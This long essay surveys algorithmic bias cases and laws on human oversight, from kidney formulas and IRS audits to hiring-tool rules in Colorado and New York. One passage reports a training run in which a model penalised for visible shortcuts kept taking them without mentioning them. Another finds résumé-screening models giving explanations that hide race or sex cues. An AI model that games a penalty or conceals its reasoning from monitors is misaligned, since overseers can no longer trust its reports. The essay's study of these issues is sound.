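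Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a formula without race. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the network that runs the country's transplant list made race-neutral calculations compulsory for new registrations in June 2022. That change did not help Black patients who were already on the list and might have joined it sooner. From January 2023, another rule required hospitals to find those patients and restore the time they had lost.

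The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, but many others had gained none. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up the 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for a correction.

| What had happened by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
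| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had come off the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Almost as many others gained none because nobody could produce the old blood tests that would have shown when they qualified. Repairing past harm required these records, although changing the formula for future patients did not. Extra waiting time does not guarantee a kidney, and neither figure shows how many people received a transplant who otherwise would not have.

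Taking race out of a formula does not always correct a skewed pattern. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* studied a model of cancer risk whose data on family history were less complete for Black patients. Without race as an input, the model underestimated their risk. Black people made up 66.1 percent of the half it rated at highest risk, compared with 74.4 percent when the model used race. If doctors offered screening to the people with the highest scores, using the race-blind model would lead them to offer it to fewer Black patients.

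### Whom the tax authority audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't know taxpayers' race and can't use it to decide whom to audit. But *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as everyone else.

To compare groups without data on race, the researchers used each person's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. The errors in these estimates can distort the measured gap between groups. One way of using the probabilities tends to understate the gap and another tends to overstate it, so the researchers reported the two results as lower and upper limits. They tested the approach on voters in North Carolina, who can state their race when they register.

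Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. The IRS prioritized finding wrongly claimed credits, such as those for a child who did not qualify, over finding the largest amounts of unpaid tax. The researchers used results from the IRS's research audits of randomly chosen returns to simulate a different target. If the IRS had audited the same number of credit claimants but looked for the most underpaid tax overall, it would have audited Black claimants less often. It would also have had to examine more business income, which takes more work than checking by post whether a child qualifies.

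As with the health-care algorithm, the skew came largely from the choice of target, and changing the target removed much of it in a simulation. The IRS had the power to act and did so fairly quickly. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding. In September he announced a large cut in postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, along with changes to how the agency chose cases.

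The cut should spare many Black taxpayers an audit, but it may not make selection more even. If audits fell by the same proportion for all credit claimants, the ratio between Black and other claimants' audit rates would stay the same, and only the change in selection could alter it. The version of the study published in an economics journal in 2025 still covers audits of 2014 returns, so it can't show what the IRS's changes did. That would require repeating the calculation on recent audits.

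### A student-grant rule and a table of national origins

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays the grants used an algorithm to decide whose living arrangements to check. The algorithm was a simple points system with three inputs, and it gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. Staff used the resulting risk category to choose which students to investigate.

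In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The agency had no data on its students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office, which could supply figures for groups but not individual records. For each combination of course, age and distance, the office gave the share of students with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

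That was nearly enough, because the algorithm gave the same score to every student with the same combination of inputs. An auditor could look up the score for each combination and count the students of each background who had that combination. This would have been impossible with a model that used hundreds of inputs, because almost every student would have had a unique combination.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used the case to test a method for auditors who don't have even the totals. It works like this:

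1. The software starts with all the students in one group and records which of them the algorithm labelled high risk.
2. It takes the group in which the labels vary most and splits it in two, putting students with similar courses, ages and distances together.
3. It repeats this until further splits would make the groups too small.
4. It then checks, on a fifth of the students whom it had set aside, whether the labels in each group differ from those of everyone else by more than chance.

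For 2014 the method produced three groups.

| Group | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If the algorithm had labelled students of both backgrounds high risk at the same rate within each group, these figures would mean that it labelled about 28 percent of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18 percent of the others. The true gap may be larger, because background and risk score may also be linked within the groups.

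The first three columns mostly reflect the algorithm's own rule, since a points system that penalises vocational students will produce a high-scoring group with many vocational students in it. Only the statistics office's table linked that group to migration. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the method as a starting point for human experts, not a test for discrimination. An auditor can use it to decide which group to examine, but someone has to know or suspect who is in that group.

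The audit also could not establish how often the algorithm was wrong about each group. Of the nearly 300,000 students in the two years studied, the true outcome was available only for the 3,179 whom the agency had checked by hand, and staff had used the scores in choosing whom to check. Under European law, though, a neutral rule that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage needs a justification, and the government did not defend this one. In 2024 the minister apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation. The rule consisted of three tables of points, which staff could have changed quickly if they had known there was a reason to, but it had been in use for over ten years and more than 350,000 students had received a score.

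### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam looked for bias in its Smart Check model before relying on it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that staff should investigate for mistakes or fraud. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, withheld nationality and gender from it, and consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

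Smart Check learned from past investigations. When the team tested it, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less.

Here is an example of the standard version of this technique, with invented numbers. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 investigations, half of which found an error. Of the 400 migrants investigated, 240 had made an error, as had 260 of the 600 other applicants. If errors were unrelated to migration, half of the migrants, or 200, would have made one. Each migrant with an error therefore gets a weight of 200 ÷ 240, or 0.83, and each of the 160 migrants without one gets 200 ÷ 160, or 1.25. Other applicants get a weight of 300 ÷ 260, or 1.15, if they made an error and 300 ÷ 340, or 0.88, if they didn't. In the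 weighted data, both groups have an error rate of 50 percent, so a model trained on it is less likely to treat signs of migration as signs of error.

After the reweighting in Amsterdam, tests showed that Smart Check was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But when the city piloted it on new applications in 2023, it showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city stopped the project that November and went back to relying on its staff.

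The investigation does not establish why the bias changed. Reweighting balances the groups in the old data, but new applicants may differ from the people in it. That data was also a skewed sample, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. The pilot was short, so each group may have had so few wrong flags that chance could have affected the result.

Amsterdam did most of what Mullainathan recommends. It kept records, looked for gaps between groups, changed the system and measured again, but the change did not hold when the model was used on real applicants. This counts against premise 6. The pattern review still succeeded, because the city found the new bias within months instead of after ten years. But the city had no fair alternative that it had tested equally hard, and the caseworkers who took back the job may have a skew of their own.

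### A tool that stopped recommending release

In all the cases so far, the people who altered a system wanted to make it fairer, or at least had to appear to. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made a system harsher. When ICE arrests someone for deportation, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment rates the danger they pose to the public and the likelihood that they will abscond. The program originally recommended detaining the person, releasing them or leaving the choice to a supervisor. Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had altered the program the previous year so that it no longer recommended release for anyone, and ICE confirmed the change.

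The New York Civil Liberties Union later obtained records for the agency's New York office. ICE released about 47 percent of the people the program had rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3 percent between June 2017 and September 2019. The software can't explain the whole drop, because the Trump administration had also told officers to detain more people, and officers could still override a recommendation to detain. But the edit removed the only output an officer could have cited in support of release.

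With a single edit, ICE changed every later recommendation its system made in the country. Biased software is easier to fix than biased people because one edit can have this effect, but whoever controls the system can also use such edits for other purposes. ICE used this one to make low-risk detainees worse off.

The program kept rating people as low risk after it had stopped recommending their release. The civil-liberties lawyers used those ratings, which a purely human process might not have produced, to show that ICE was detaining people it did not itself consider dangerous.

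### Telling a language model not to discriminate

A language model seems even easier to adjust, because its user can write instructions in plain English. An employer that uses one to screen résumés can tell it not to discriminate by race or sex. Karvonen and Marks tested such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models from several companies the same résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

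With a short, simple prompt, the instructions against bias worked, and the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and a demand to be selective, such as accepting only the top tenth of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the instructions were still there. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

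An employer who tested its instruction on the simple prompt would have concluded that the problem was solved. The models' written explanations would not have revealed otherwise, because they gave no hint that race or sex had played a part. Removing the names was not enough, since the models were also influenced by cues such as which college a candidate had attended.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models were running. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. This is promising for premise 5, though the result comes from test résumés and covers only the traits the researchers chose to neutralise. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and a company that rents a model over the internet can only edit its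 own prompt.

Widening the search turns up far more gaps than anyone can investigate. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views and make everyday choices, such as how to book childcare. They found 506 scenarios in which the groups chose differently. In one set of 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters picked formal channels, such as an online portal, 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for white, Black and Asian characters. Because the model made choices as these people rather than judging them, the study is more relevant to assistants that act for their users than to hiring.

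The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They started from 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if no gap appeared. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and four attempts at each combination, chance alone could have produced up to about 150 cases, so most of the findings are probably real. The researchers could also easily have missed gaps, because each group had 20 characters and a simple comparison of two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about 43 percentage points or more.

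The team then asked 500 American adults which cases most deserved a review. Their choices depended less on the size of the gap than on how serious the situation was and whether everyone in a group had chosen alike. Some people objected to a stereotype that others accepted as realistic. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm on meeting a stranger, one participant thought it made women look overly fearful and another found it true to life. Alexander and colleagues had told all the participants that the gaps came from simulations, not from real people's behaviour. So even people who see the whole pattern, with the gap already calculated, may not agree that anything is wrong (premise 4).

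Penalising a visible fault also risks hiding it. Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which engineers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

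The example concerns shortcuts, not discrimination, but a screening model that an employer trains not to mention race might likewise stop mentioning it and keep using it. Even without such training, Karvonen and Marks's models made skewed choices and gave explanations that showed no sign of bias. It is safer for an auditor to measure selection rates on matched résumés, because those rates do not depend on what a model writes about itself.

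### Obstacles to finding a pattern and keeping it fixed

| System | Effect in tests | Effect in use | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care algorithm | 84% less bias on stored data | Unknown | The manufacturer |
| Kidney formula | Not a prediction from a test | Over 14,300 people gained waiting time | The transplant network |
| US tax audits | Fewer audits of Black credit claimants | Unknown | The IRS |
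| Smart Check | Similar rates of wrong flags | New skew against Dutch nationals and women | The city |
| Detention program | None reported | Far fewer low-risk people released in New York | ICE |
| Language models screening résumés | Gaps below 2.5 points | Unknown | Whoever can edit the model's internals |

The kidney formula was the clearest success in the table and also the simplest system. It had a handful of inputs, including race itself, and anyone could read it. The tax and student-grant audits had to work around missing data on the trait they were checking. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and many organisations avoid collecting it to protect people. Inference from names works for large groups but is less reliable for small ones. The Dutch audit put everyone with a non-European background into a single category, which could hide a much larger gap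 for students from one country.

Even good data on who belongs to which group doesn't show which decision each person deserved. The IRS could compare targets because it audits some returns at random. A welfare office or a grants agency could do the same by investigating a small random sample, though this would trouble some people whom nobody suspects. Without a random sample, the agency mostly learns about people its model or staff already distrusted.

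Auditors need adequate records as well as permission to see them. Obermeyer and his colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health, and they call this a rare opportunity. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often treat documentation as slow and optional work, so the records an auditor needs may never have been made. Without them, an outsider can query the model and measure a gap, but may be unable to trace it to a target or an input.

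A result also goes out of date. By 2019 only vocational students were eligible for the Dutch grant, so the agency was applying an unchanged points system, built for the whole student population, to a very different group. The supplier of a rented language model may replace it, and an instruction that worked on the old version needs testing again on the new one.

The system's owner has to want to fix it, or someone has to force the owner to. UnitedHealth had a working prototype of a fix and a letter from regulators, but it is not publicly known whether the fix reached patients. Amsterdam ended its own project and opened its records to journalists. In New York, the fall in releases had been visible in ICE's records for nearly three years before a federal judge ordered the agency in March 2020 to stop detaining people without an individual decision.

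## What laws require: a reviewer for each case or an audit of the pattern

When a system's owner doesn't want to look for unfairness, the law can require it. But most laws on algorithmic decisions require review of individual cases, and only a few require anyone to examine the overall pattern of decisions.

### Forty-one policies

Green collected 41 official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They include laws and bills from several continents, guidance from public bodies, and court rulings and manuals on contested American risk tools such as COMPAS. He found three approaches to oversight.

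| What the policy asks for | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by automated means, or extra rights for people who receive them | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the rule |
| Staff keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People tend to override it in the wrong cases |
| Human input must be "meaningful" | 7 | None of the policies defines the word precisely |

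Twelve policies in the first group let people request human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know how to ask.

The third approach is the most demanding. Its supporters usually say reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green replies that judges can already disagree and often use that power badly. Explanations don't reliably help people find errors, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the algorithm.

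His first finding is therefore that people can't reliably do what these policies require. The laboratory evidence mostly supports him. The field evidence is more mixed, and he acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores.

Green's second finding is that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change them.

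In all ten of the survey's documents about the American risk tools, officials offer discretion as reassurance. The survey doesn't show that agencies would have dropped the tools without that reassurance, which is harder to establish.

Green wants to replace this kind of oversight with a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. If officials would trust an algorithm only if people often overrode it, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

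This would move the main check from the loan officer to the people who choose the system. An agency would also need to repeat the check on real decisions after approving the system, because Amsterdam's welfare model passed its tests and then showed a new bias in the pilot.

### Reasons for a reviewer besides accuracy

One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A woman who is refused a benefit may want someone to hear her account, give her reasons and reconsider, and she has a fair claim to this even if reviewed decisions are no more accurate on average than the original ones. Green partly agrees. Citing Reuben Binns, he grants that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

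These aims require a fuller review than many policies guarantee. The loan applicant with an eleven-month gap in her employment needed an officer who would ask about it and listen to her answer. Patients whose claims Cigna denied in batches got no such review. Dignity is a good reason to offer a proper hearing on request, but it does little to justify having someone sign every output. Protecting dignity also does not correct a skewed pattern in the model's outputs.

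### Europe and Britain: when is a decision automated?

Many of the laws in Green's first group follow Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to or that a law authorises. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

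A rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means gives a company a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Two court rulings have made it harder to avoid the rule this way.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. It was unclear whether SCHUFA had made a decision, because it only supplied the score and the lender refused the loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law's protection.

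The second concerned Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch district court accepted this in 2021. But in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for several of the drivers, the human role had been little more than symbolic.

Both rulings depended on how much a person contributed to the decision, which an override rate can't establish by itself. A company that proves its reviewers are diligent avoids Article 22 without anyone checking whether its scores disadvantage a group. Article 22 itself doesn't require organisations to use appropriate statistical procedures or prevent discriminatory effects. One of the GDPR's recitals advises them to do both, but recitals help to interpret the law and aren't binding by themselves.

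Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. An organisation can therefore no longer avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer, at least on paper. But the Act permits automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards all apply to individual cases. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

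### The AI Act and the reviewer's state of mind

The EU's AI Act regulates the design as well as the use of "high-risk" systems, including many of those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

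Awareness may not achieve much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning people about a discriminatory AI did not make them follow it less. Awareness is also hard to inspect. A regulator can check that a warning appeared on screen or that a training course took place, but neither is evidence that a reviewer catches errors.

Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring pattern review. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. If they can't find and correct such biases any other way, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, which removes one obstacle that European auditors have faced. High-risk systems must keep logs, and developers must monitor how they perform after sale. All this would be useful to an analyst, but developers have the main duties to look for bias, and the Act does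 not require an employer to calculate selection rates for its own applicants.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has warned against expecting too much of overseers. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that it considers mistaken, including these:

- The system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for.
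- It will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Its recommendations do not affect the person's own judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The person has real authority to disagree.
- People and machines do better together.

The paper advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is stricter than Article 22, because the organisation would have to plan for reviewers who add nothing.

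The paper concentrates on real-time oversight, which it describes as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This reasoning holds for a single wrong decision but applies less well to a skew between groups, as one of the paper's examples suggests. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, with disadvantaged students hit hardest. The regulator's outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days of publishing the A-level results. Students had all received their results on the same morning and could compare them, which must have made the pattern much easier to see than if the decisions had been issued one at a time.

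### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has replaced a law aimed at AI systems with one aimed mainly at individual decisions. The original 2024 act would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the replacement, signed in May 2026, drops all three requirements and focuses on telling people about adverse decisions.

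Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, know the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. Green complains that lawmakers leave "meaningful" undefined. This law defines it by how the reviewer works, but sets no standard for how many errors the reviewer should catch.

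The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the most important one in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If an employer looks at a tool's score, ranking or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the law presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

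In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it if there is evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

This is a better test than whether a reviewer is present, because it covers the working conditions that Poland's job counsellors lacked. It also has two drawbacks.

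An employer that rebuts the presumption has shown that the score did not materially influence the decision, so the law no longer covers the tool and applicants lose its rights to an explanation and a second review. Much like the court in *Loomis*, the employer defends the score by arguing that it made little difference. But evidence of a careful review does not prove that the score had no influence, because reviewers may misjudge how much they relied on it.

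The other problem is that the rules count an employer's past decision against the tool's output as helpful evidence. The state's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), similarly treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. But an override may be wrong, and an employer could produce this evidence by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Green makes a related criticism of European guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign.

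An applicant who asks for a second review gets an acknowledgement within 10 days and an answer within 45. AI may not assist the reviewer, so one model can't approve another's mistakes. This ban might also rule out software like the monitor that compares an applicant with invented ones, depending on how the state interprets the statute's broad definition of an automated tool.

The August draft did allow a single complaint to lead to an audit of the system itself. In one of its examples, a landlord's tool predicts that a tenant with a perfect payment record is unlikely to pay rent. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the tool, and the landlord can then correct it and run the decision again. In another example, a shop's system refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, so no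 further review is necessary. A complaint could therefore prompt an audit if the result looked absurd, but a faulty rule that worked as designed would pass review.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. A court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

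### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, according to *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen explains that California's regulations exclude any system whose outputs receive meaningful human review, whereas Colorado's law has no blanket exclusion of this kind. A company can therefore avoid California's rules altogether by having someone meaningfully review its system's outputs.

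California's governor signed SB 947, a separate law on employment, on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. According to the bill summary in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must notify the worker, and the law starts on 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the bill as the first of its kind in the country in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

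Corroboration works better for dismissals than for many other decisions. If software reports that a driver missed ten deliveries, a manager can check whether that is true. But the manager could confirm every such report and still not learn that the software monitors some groups of workers more closely than others.

### New York City's ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an audit of a tool's pattern of outputs. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

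The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under discrimination law. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

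When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. That can hide a large gap among the people an employer actually interviews. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, then 6 percent of the women and 14 percent of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

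For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest had not necessarily broken the law, because New York City's rules cover only tools that largely determine the decision. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption.

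New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Two complaints are not evidence that the tools were fair, because a rejected candidate may not know that an employer used a tool and can't see its selection rates. The city's rule is about patterns, but the city relied largely on individuals to report violations. Its enforcement therefore has the same weakness Green found in the right to ask for human intervention.

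### One hiring model under each rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company. Its model recommends interviews for 300 of the men and 200 of the women, and a recruiter reads every file and agrees with the model each time. Every rejected applicant lacks something the company could reasonably want, such as a certificate or another year of experience. But the model gives too much weight to unbroken experience, which has little to do with job performance.

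| Rule | What happens | Does it reveal the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies only if the recruiter's role is a token one; applicants may then have their own cases reviewed | No |
| British 2025 Act | Much the same, with a test of meaningful involvement | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The recruiter can understand, question and override each output | No |
| EU AI Act, duties on data | The developer looks for bias in its training and test data | Perhaps, before sale |
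| Colorado | Rejected applicants receive reasons and can ask for a second review, unless the company rebuts the presumption | Unlikely |
| California, SB 947 | Does not cover hiring | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The auditor publishes a ratio of 0.67 for women | Yes, if the law applies |

The first three rules can all work as lawmakers intended without anyone discovering that a man is one and a half times as likely as a woman to get an interview. In Colorado, a woman who asked for a second review would probably hear that she did lack the experience. The reviewer would learn more only by questioning the value of that criterion or by looking at many complaints together.

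The gap could go undetected even under New York's rule. If the recruiter gives the model's recommendation no more weight than an applicant's work samples, and doesn't let it overrule other conclusions, the company can decide that the law doesn't apply. Nobody would then audit the pattern, because a diligent person reviews each case.

The law also allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose four other companies of the same size each interview 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. Across all five, the tool selects 30 percent of men and 28 percent of women, and the ratio is 0.93. The company with the skew could post that figure on its website.

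To catch this model reliably, a law would have to make the company calculate selection rates for its own applicants at its actual cut-off, whether or not a recruiter reads every file. The ratio of those rates still wouldn't show whether the gap was justified. Somebody would also have to check whether unbroken experience predicts good work, which requires records of how the company's hires performed. Colorado makes companies keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act.

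## System adjustment compared with legislation and constitutional change

Premise 7 of the argument is that people can adjust a system faster than they can reform other people or the law. The value of a repair also depends on its reach (how many decisions and organisations it affects), its durability (how hard it is to undo) and its legitimacy, which is greater when the people it affects had some say in it and can challenge the results. Two American histories, one about death sentences and one about cocaine, show how slowly the law can respond to a pattern that researchers have already found.

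### The pattern in Georgia's death sentences

In 1978 a court in Georgia sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers later challenged the sentence with a study, led by the law professor David Baldus, of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. It was a pattern review of decisions made entirely by people.

| Defendant and victim | Sentenced to death |
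|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 1% |

Georgia courts seldom imposed death for killing a Black person, and the sentencing rates imply that only about one in seven Black defendants had a white victim. As a result, 4 percent of Black defendants received a death sentence overall, compared with 7 percent of white defendants. An analyst who compared only the defendants would have wrongly concluded that Georgia was more lenient towards Black people.

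Baldus and his colleagues took account of 230 other factors that might explain the gap. In a model with 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, while the defendant's race made little difference. The effect was greatest in moderately severe cases, like McCleskey's, where juries had a real choice. In those cases, 34 percent of people who had killed a white person received a death sentence, compared with 14 percent of people who had killed a Black person. At the lower rate, 20 of every 34 people sentenced to death for killing a white person would have been spared, but nobody could identify which 20, just as nobody could identify the ten borderline applicants who missed out on loans.

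A lower court had found the study's data incomplete and its models unstable. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the statistics were valid and still upheld the sentence, 5–4. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that McCleskey had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The study could show only a risk that race had affected some sentences. Powell also feared that accepting the claim would invite similar ones about every kind of punishment, and even about defendants' looks. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan replied that the purpose of regression is to find patterns across many decisions, even when nobody can reconstruct how any one of them was made. He argued that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment protects people from a serious risk of an arbitrary sentence, so McCleskey did not have to prove that his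 own was arbitrary.

One of Powell's reasons would be weaker against an algorithm. He accepted that an unexplained gap in one employer's decisions over time can reveal a consistent policy, but Georgia's figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries. A model that scored every defendant in the state would be more like the employer. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, which Jung and colleagues discuss, a federal court heard regression evidence about a single police department and ruled that its pedestrian stops were unconstitutional. But a defendant scored by a model would still have to prove discriminatory purpose, which is hard if the developer left race out of the model and did not want the result.

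Powell wrote that McCleskey's arguments were best presented to legislatures. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. That year Powell, by then retired, told his biographer that he would change his vote in the case.

### Two legislatures respond

Kentucky responded to the ruling with a narrow law in 1998. North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009, passed 22 years after the ruling, went further. It let death row prisoners use statistics from their county, their district or the whole state to show that race had been a significant factor in death sentences there. Those who succeeded would have their sentences reduced to life without parole.

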